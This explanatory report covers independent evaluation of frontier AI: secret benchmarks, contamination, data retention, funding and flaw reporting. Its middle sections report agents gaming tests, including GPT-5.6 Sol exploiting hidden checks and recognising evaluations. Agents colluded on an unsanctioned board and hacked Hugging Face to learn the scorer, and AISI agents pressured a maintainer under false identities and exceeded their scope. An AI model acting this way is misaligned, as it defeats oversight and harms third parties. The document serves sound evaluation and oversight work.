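# Incentives for independent evaluation of frontier AI models and the disclosure of test content

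## What independent evaluators do and why they keep some tests secret

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that develop these models test them before release and describe the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Independent evaluators are people and organizations outside the developer who test its models and reach their own conclusions. They check the developer's claims and look for abilities and faults it missed.

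Most evaluations give a model questions, tasks or scenarios and grade its responses. A benchmark is a fixed set of these, with a scoring rule, used to test many models. Evaluators have traditionally published their benchmarks in full, so anyone can read the questions, including the companies whose models will later be tested. This leads to contamination, in which test questions or close variants of them end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4 as an example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the model was remembering answers much more than solving problems.

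Many evaluators have responded by withholding some or all of their questions. This protects the scores, but outsiders can no longer read the test and judge whether it is good.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most evaluations of frontier AI models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards, counted 68% of the evaluations in them as internal. By one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, only a few dozen organisations worldwide do outside evaluations.

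Several of the best-known outside evaluators are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what models can do on their own, SecureBio tests what they know about biology, and the ARC Prize Foundation sets puzzles that a model should not be able to solve from memory. Others are companies. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run many tests on new releases, and Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards. Developers also hire contractors. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with close to the access an employee has.

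Governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. University groups also build benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM. So do individuals, who may be unpaid. For example, The Decoder, a technology news site, has reported scores from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games.

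An evaluator can easily show that it is separate from the developer, but reaching its own conclusions is harder because developers hold most of what it needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how everyone interprets the results. An evaluator that takes a fee has an obvious conflict of interest, but one that takes none can still depend on the developer's goodwill. According to NPR, METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but its rules deny donors any access to unpublished tasks and any say over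 when results appear, and bar staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about testing it. Independence therefore comes in degrees, and outsiders mostly have to judge it from what the evaluator chooses to disclose.

### One test from start to finish

ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the ARC Prize Foundation's series, illustrates how a test works and where its content can leak. Each task presents a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

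The foundation wants puzzles that humans can solve, so it starts by writing tasks and trying them on people. It makes some of these tasks public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a further 120 are semi-private, meaning that the foundation does not publish them but does run them on developers' servers, and another 120 stay fully private. Publication is the most direct way for test content to reach developers. In its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, warns that even when only part of a test is released, developers can use those questions to generate synthetic ones and train on them, so an evaluator must hold back a large share of the test to reduce the risk substantially.

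Next the evaluator needs access to the model. If the model is already on sale, the evaluator needs an account with the developer's API, which lets a customer's software send prompts to the model and receive its responses. If the model is unreleased, the developer has to agree to give access and usually sets the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in most outside evaluations, evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Evaluators may also have little time. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says 20 or more are often necessary. To save time, the AI Security Institute designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before it receives the model.

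A developer that commissions a test may also obtain its questions under the contract. An evaluator's other business can give developers a similar advantage even if no one shares the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) concerns firms that sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models on private tests. If the same experts write the training data and the test questions to similar patterns, the firm's clients could score better than their models deserve.

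The evaluator then runs the test. Developers do not hand over the model itself, so the evaluator must send every question to their servers, where they could log it. One run of ARC-AGI-2 exposes all 120 semi-private tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps web search off during testing, because a model that looked up part of a task would send that part over the web. Grading ARC-AGI-2 is simple because software can compare the model's grid with the correct one. Open-ended questions take more work to grade. For these, the AI Security Institute has experts write a marking guide, uses a language model to apply it, and calibrates the model's grading against scores from human experts.

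ARC Prize commits to publishing its scores within 30 days of a model's release, or of the end of testing if the model is already out. For the public tasks, it also posts the model's outputs and its score on each task. Test content also spreads through online discussion once results are out. People post solutions, copy out tasks that a model failed in a striking way, and argue about the answer key, and developers later collect much of the web for training. Some evaluators put a "canary string" in their files, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test and filter it out, but this does little when someone restates a question in their own words.

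Finally, the evaluator uses the same tasks on the next model. Reuse makes scores comparable over time, but each new run exposes the tasks again. Reused tests also eventually saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 at both of the reasoning settings tested, so the extra effort of the higher setting did not raise the score. Even before a test saturates, small differences in scores may be due to chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. Keeping a test secret does not prevent saturation, because a model that has really become good at the task will score high whether or not the test has been published.

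### What a no-retention agreement promises

Evaluators who send withheld questions to a developer's servers usually ask for a no-retention agreement. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, not to let its staff review them, and not to train on business customers' data unless those customers opt in. The one stated exception is for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every provider it tests but acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time.

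Developers do not always offer such terms. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default on its most capable models because, it says, some misuse shows up only across many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model under this policy in June 2026. ARC Prize seems to have tested the model later, since AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified*, a price-comparison page, listed a verified score for it by October. That page is weak evidence, however, and does not include the terms of the test. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now describes a temporary no-retention option for eligible customers' "own internal business applications", a phrase that does not clearly cover a benchmark run.

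Even when a developer signs an agreement to protect test prompts, the evaluator cannot check that it complies. The evaluator sees only the model's answers, which don't reveal whether the developer deleted the prompts or copied them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, describes the long-standing protection for outside test prompts as a combination of zero-logging protocols and contractual safeguards. An evaluator can seek redress under a contract only after it discovers a breach.

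ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model becomes good enough to approach full marks on both. An evaluator who trusts such an agreement is therefore relying on the developer's word, though none of this is evidence that any developer has broken one.

### Content, design and findings

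An evaluator can disclose test content, test design and findings separately, but arguments about "open" and "secret" tests often conflate them. Test content is the questions, tasks, answer keys and grading scripts. Test design is what the test is meant to measure and how the evaluator chooses, runs and scores the items. Findings are the resulting scores, observations and conclusions.

In its long-running test of face-recognition software, NIST withholds the photographs, often even after an evaluation has ended. It publishes its protocols and error measures, although Truong and colleagues rate the openness of the design as only moderate because some details of the tasks remain hidden. NIST also publishes detailed reports that rank vendors and examine problems such as demographic bias. A buyer can thus learn how each product performed, and roughly how NIST measured this, without seeing the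 test images.

The effect of secrecy depends on whether an evaluator withholds a test's content, design or findings. Keeping the content secret makes it harder to train a model for the test. Keeping the design secret mainly prevents outsiders from checking whether a "reasoning" test measures reasoning, which is why Truong and colleagues favour secret content with open design. If the findings are secret, the public sees only what the developer puts in its system card, which may give few details of how an evaluator reached a result.

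A developer that can take a test repeatedly learns from the results which answers score well, even without seeing the questions in advance. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions, compare the responses of two anonymous models and vote, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. Meta still reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest.

Evaluators can also disclose different amounts to different audiences. ISED distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The distinction matters most for tests about weapons or hacking. Evaluators withhold those questions because the questions themselves are dangerous, and would have to even if no model ever trained on them.

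### What evaluators stand to gain

Building and running a test takes money and expert time. An evaluator's return is what it gains from the test minus what it spends on it. The gain can take several forms, and publishing the test's content affects each one differently.

Publishing a test usually reduces the evaluator's income. A company that charges for access to a private test, or for advice based on one, has little left to sell once anyone can download the questions. The exception is an evaluator whose funder pays for a public resource, such as a university group with a grant, whose main purpose may be to publish the benchmark. Developers also have reasons to want outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum is their industry body, and its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists confirming safety claims, adding an independent method and supplementing expertise. A test can confirm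 very little about a model that has already trained on it.

Both publishing a test and withholding it can help an evaluator's reputation. Other researchers can use, cite and correct a published test, and HELM gets much of its reputation from letting outsiders audit nearly all of it. But if developers train on the questions, the scores lose their meaning and the test loses its good reputation. A withheld test's scores stay credible for longer, provided that people already trust whoever runs it. This favours a government institute or a well-known non-profit over a newcomer.

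To influence policy, evaluators need officials to believe their findings. Publishing test questions helps to the extent that independent experts can examine the questions and vouch for them, but it hurts once models train on the questions and appear more capable than they are. A state evaluator can partly avoid this tradeoff by showing sensitive material to officials in private.

An evaluator who mainly wants safer models needs the developer to learn about faults and fix them. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a developer that strengthens its safeguards after hearing about specific attacks. Reporting the attacks privately lets the developer do this, while publishing them would also teach them to anyone who wanted to use them. Even after a private report, however, the developer can train away the reported failures without fixing the underlying weakness, and the evaluator then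 needs new questions to find out whether the weakness remains.

Whether secrecy is worthwhile for evaluators, and for everyone who relies on them, turns on three questions:

- Can they sustain the effort? Withheld tests need replacing as they leak or saturate, and Tech Policy Press has carried the argument that the philanthropic money behind much of the field is unpredictable and insufficient.
- What does withholding content do to an evaluator's return? It may preserve a test's value for longer, but it also gives up the users, citations and free corrections that a published test attracts.
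- What does secrecy cost in checking by others? As Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *P4Bench*, point out, the public must trust the organiser of a private benchmark to validate the problems, run the evaluation, verify the answers and report the scores.

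## What outside evaluators have found that public benchmarks missed

Keeping a test secret is worthwhile only if outside evaluation finds things that developers and published benchmarks miss. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show some of what it can find. One measured a single model, two investigated AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own, using software tools) that went beyond their instructions, and one reviewed what developers report about the social effects of their models. Secret questions contributed surprisingly little to the findings. In all four studies, people learned most by reading records that a benchmark score leaves out.

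### How METR counted cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the set has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

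OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the text a model generates while working towards an answer). METR found that the model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden checks or the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

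| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend heavily on the longest tasks, which show where a model starts to fail. If a model cheats on many of those tasks and the evaluator counts the attempts as successes, the model hardly seems to fail, and the estimate far exceeds the length of the longest task in the set. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, so the middle estimate is extremely uncertain, and the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

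METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research work. Because its independent measurement had broken down, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

A published benchmark with automatic scoring would probably have recorded many of the cheating attempts as passes, making the model look stronger than it was. METR caught them by examining how the model reached its answers. Keeping the tasks out of training data would not have solved the problem, because the model tried to get the answers during the test. An evaluator therefore has to protect withheld content from the model as well as from the developer. METR thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can also change how often the model cheats.

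METR published the estimates, its definition of cheating and two brief examples. It did not publish any of the tasks or state how many people or runs the work took. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI noticed and shared internal incidents, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is weak because it relies on the cases that somebody caught. METR partly concedes this, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and Fortune's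 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. The attack counts against relying on OpenAI's monitoring, though it doesn't refute METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, since most of those agents ran on a different, unreleased model.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After the attack, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine what the agents had done. Their 91-page account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

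The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no fee but used free API credits worth roughly $400,000 to analyse the data.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

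An ExploitGym score would not have revealed any of this, because it records whether an agent completed its task, not whether agents helped one another cheat. Agents also used the benchmark's published paper to work out how OpenAI would score them, and many then put great effort into defeating a check described there, which OpenAI had apparently never switched on. A capable model can read a published test design during the test and use it to plan around the scoring, a drawback of openness that is easy to overlook. One incident can't establish how common this is, but an evaluator who publishes a detailed account of its grading should expect it.

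Three people could not read the whole record in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found a number of errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while, and they expect that others remain. Mother Jones criticised the inquiry on this ground, quoting a post by Greenblatt, one of the three, that described the AI agents' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents that did the reading also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the agents under investigation. If the model tends to overlook or excuse its own kind of misbehaviour, the analysis could have the same flaw.

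The investigators had better evidence that the record was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript they held, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They could do this only because OpenAI had let them return. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received the broader set, which covered agents that had used the board whether or not they attacked anyone.

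The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on in advance did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, but outsiders cannot check this without the transcripts.

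The investigators also acknowledge that they knew while writing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Live internet access at the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in the summer of 2026 to compare a new simulated computer network with an existing one. To find out the most the models could do, the staff gave them access to the live internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

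AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These numbers do not give a reliable failure rate because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the correct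 instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or tell when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

A benchmark would have recorded whether each agent solved the challenge, but not whom it deceived. AISI's evaluation was not designed to catch this either. Three days after the first of these actions, its security team noticed through general monitoring that unusual data was leaving the system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. If the agent had been less conspicuous, the exercise might have ended with a comparison of two networks and no finding about deception.

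AISI published more than many evaluators do. Its 35-page technical report names five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI's summary describes the agents' behaviour without reproducing the challenge. AISI intends to have METR review the incident and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests. These measures will presumably make each test more expensive. They also reflect a risk that evaluators of question-and-answer benchmarks never had to consider, that the test itself might hurt somebody.

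### What developers leave out about social impact

Outside evaluators also find faults in what developers report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scored each source from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source scored 0 if it reported nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

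Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The developers' reports had also become less detailed over time, particularly on bias and environmental impact. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias in its early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably makes outsiders look better than they are. The researchers found most outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly every paper was bound to contain a fairly detailed evaluation. A developer's report on a new model, however, scored 0 on any subject it skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the evaluation was. The decline over time is better evidence because it compares developers with their own past reports.

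Capability benchmarks could not have revealed these omissions, because they do not measure emissions or working conditions. Some omissions, especially on privacy and labour, occur because the subjects are hard to measure. But the researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and some gave less flattering reasons. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing models for bias themselves. But developers' secrecy about how much energy they used and what they paid their data labellers is harmful, because outsiders cannot work these out however well they design their tests.

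The review's 35 authors searched for sources from July to October 2025. Two people independently scored 390 of the items to see how well they agreed. Reuel and colleagues released their dataset, so anyone can check the scores. Of the four pieces of work, the review is the easiest for an outsider to check and the only one that needed no developer's permission.

### Faults that nobody found

A single evaluation can prove that a fault exists, but it doesn't show how many others the evaluators missed. In principle, two teams could estimate this by testing the same model separately. Suppose one team found 20 faults and the other found 15, with 10 in common. The second team would have found half of the first team's faults. If it also found about half of all the faults, there would be around 30, including five that neither team had found. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams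 tend to find the obvious faults first. None of the four pieces of work included a comparison of this kind.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time all lead evaluators to overlook dangerous abilities. Most evaluators can send prompts and read the responses, but they cannot inspect the model's internal workings or train it further to see what more it could do. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. That leaves little time to repair a broken test or follow up an odd result. Charnock and colleagues add that more access would reduce false alarms, because evaluators could repeat their tests and put the results in context.

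More time would not help if models behave differently when they detect a test. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that this is already undermining evaluation. During its tests, METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A clean result could therefore mean that a model is safe, that the evaluators looked in the wrong place, or that the model recognised the test.

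The time and money spent on each finding are just as hard to work out. The Hugging Face inquiry is the best documented. It took no more than 18 person-days on site plus the API credits, but that leaves out the writing, the work done elsewhere and the time of OpenAI's staff. AISI and METR gave no comparable figures for their tests. An estimate per finding would also need to include the evaluations that found nothing, which evaluators have less reason to write up, so calculating the return on outside evaluation from published successes will give a number that is too high.

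### The case for protecting unpaid finders

Many of the people who find faults in AI models are academics, security researchers and ordinary users who do not work for an evaluator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, gives three reasons to value them. There are thousands of them, far more than any developer employs to find faults. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice different things. And they have no commercial ties to the developer.

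Developers' terms of service often forbid the kind of testing that reveals safety problems, so outside researchers who report a fault risk losing their accounts or even facing legal action. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that people who test models in good faith will not face such penalties. Security research offers a precedent. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced four years ago that it would stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal law on hacking.

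HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, now offers developers a standard safe harbour for AI research. Developers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. This is a limitation because the same fault often affects several developers' models. A researcher who finds a fault in one model is not covered when testing a rival's model for it, unless the rival has also adopted the safe harbour.

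An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a developer that sees a stream of harmful prompts can't easily tell the two apart. A safe harbour can partly address this by setting conditions, such as reporting the fault promptly and not harming users. The AISI incident suggests a harder problem. AISI had permission to test the models and acted in good faith, but its agents targeted people who hadn't agreed to the tests, and a developer can't waive those people's complaints as it can its own.

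### Where a finder can report a fault

Even with legal protection, someone who finds a flaw in an AI system has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that warning a dozen organisations about a shared flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms.

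An unpaid researcher who finds a fault can post it on social media in minutes and get immediate credit. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) end up there, sometimes irresponsibly. Their alternative is FLARE-AI, a single form with six required fields, which produces a report that can go to every affected developer and database. They designed it after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including the major developers. When they released it in July 2026, however, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so it is too early to know whether it gets faults fixed any faster. The research on safe harbours and shared reporting also comes from a fairly small group of people, so agreement between these publications is not independent confirmation. Rishi Bommasani, for instance, is a lead writer of the California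 report and a contributor to FLARE-AI.

Some developers offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, but these favour security flaws. The FLARE-AI survey covered three developers' bounty programmes, those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three accepted only reports of vulnerabilities, and Google sent complaints about the content of its models' responses to a separate channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), an analysis of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that seven vendors excluded some attacks because they resulted from expected model behaviour. Amazon explained that some problems may have no clear effect on an application's security. A researcher who shows that a model gives worse medical advice to one group of patients may therefore earn nothing, even if the finding is important.

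Bounties can also limit what the public learns. All three programmes allow some form of public disclosure, according to the survey, but it records this only as yes or no, so a programme that lets finders publish whenever they like would get the same mark as one that makes them wait for the developer's approval. That difference could decide whether the work is worth doing for finders who are paid little or nothing, because their main reward is often recognition.

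### Fixing the example without fixing the fault

A developer can respond to a report by training the model to handle the reported examples, or by filtering them out, without fixing the underlying weakness. Anyone who then tried a published example would see a correct response and might conclude that the developer had fixed the weakness, even though slightly different prompts still triggered it.

A finder can check for this by holding some examples back. Suppose ten prompts all trigger the same fault. The finder reports three, waits for the developer to announce a fix, and then tries the other seven. If the model now handles the three but fails on most of the seven, the developer has fixed the reported examples but not the underlying fault. This is a very small withheld test, and it has the usual weakness that other people must trust the finder's account of the seven prompts.

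Holding examples back also has drawbacks. Engineers who see only three examples may misunderstand the fault and fix the wrong thing, and users remain exposed in the meantime. A shared reporting channel makes it harder to decide how many to share, because it sends the same examples to every affected developer at once, and each developer could patch only those examples. The finder could give the remaining prompts to a trusted third party to run after each fix, but somebody would have to pay for that work.

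## Who pays for independent evaluation

Outside evaluators get their money from donors, investors, governments and, in some cases, the developers whose models they test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards, tried to trace this funding. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards, which leaves roughly 166 for outsiders, or about two per card. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

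To make the map, the researchers identified which organisation carried out each evaluation and who funds it. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurred. Some funders would recur by chance in a field this small, so the researchers compared the pattern with what chance alone would produce and found that funding was significantly more concentrated.

Counting evaluations this way gives a quick check the same weight as a long investigation. It also covers only work that developers chose to cite. An academic study of bias published a year after a model's release, like many that Reuel and colleagues reviewed, may never appear in a system card.

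Undisclosed money is a bigger problem, because the map includes only the links that evaluators or funders have made public. A map drawn in November 2024, for example, would have shown no connection between OpenAI and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid for. Even an evaluator that discloses a lot leaves gaps. Epoch AI, the non-profit that built FrontierMath, lists its income in *Funders*, which omits donations under $70,000, may omit contracts under $30,000, and does not state what any of its contracts with developers were worth. METR names several pooled funds among its donors, but not the people who paid into them. Free computing from a developer is also easy to miss in a list of grants.

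These gaps could bias the result in either direction. Funding is more concentrated than it looks if the hidden money comes from funders already identified, and less concentrated if it comes from many small donors.

### Donations, investors and public money

METR's income has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). A summary of its tax filing, Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, gives the same figure for revenue and puts spending at $8.2 million, but dates both to 2025. No single source provided half of the revenue. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, more than five times its 2024 contributions. These commitments are promises and may cover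 several years, so the total isn't METR's annual budget.

The money comes from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, from pooled funds, and from individuals, including some at the trading firm Jane Street. METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier policy of accepting donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. METR probably loses some large gifts as a result, since these employees are well paid and many care about the subject.

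METR is independent of developers, but it lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders. The institute intends to have METR review the incident in which the institute's own test agents targeted real people. METR would then have a financial link to the body it is reviewing, much like the link that worries people when a developer pays its evaluator.

Epoch AI depends far more heavily on one donor. It states amounts for about $50 million in donations since 2022, and about 96% of that came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI also does contract work for developers, government agencies, investment firms and other evaluators, including METR, which hired it in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark.

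Some evaluators have investors instead of donors. Vals AI builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries. Its staff grew from eight people to about 30 in 2026, and in August it announced a $40 million investment, according to CNBC. Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, sells evaluations to developers. It raised $100 million in 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. Investors expect these companies to grow, and many of the companies' best potential customers are the developers whose models they evaluate.

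Government evaluators are publicly funded, so they do not need customers. In 2023, Britain set up a taskforce with £100 million, an amount that few non-profits in the field could have raised. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. Public bodies also pay private evaluators. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and Epoch AI has done paid work for British and European agencies.

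All these sums are small compared with what developers spend. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press put the annual capital spending of the top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. A company at the upper end would spend METR's $71 million in a little over six hours. Most of that spending goes on data centres, so it doesn't show how much developers spend on testing. But developers and evaluators compete for the same people, and Barnes writes that fundraising partly limits METR's recruiting because pay at AI companies has risen so fast.

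### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be hard to train for. It hired mathematicians to write several hundred original problems and published only a few samples. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. As Branford and Kraft recount in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release.

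OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, admitted that it had been a mistake not to tell mathematicians who contributed problems more about the funding. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the company. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and Besiroglu thought it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. He also said that Epoch AI was keeping a set of problems from OpenAI so that it could check scores independently. Epoch AI soon clarified that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, and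 that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Withholding only the solutions gives limited protection, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. The promise about training also left OpenAI free to run the problems on several versions of a model during development and keep whichever did best. That is a normal way to use a test a company has paid for, but OpenAI's rivals could not do the same.

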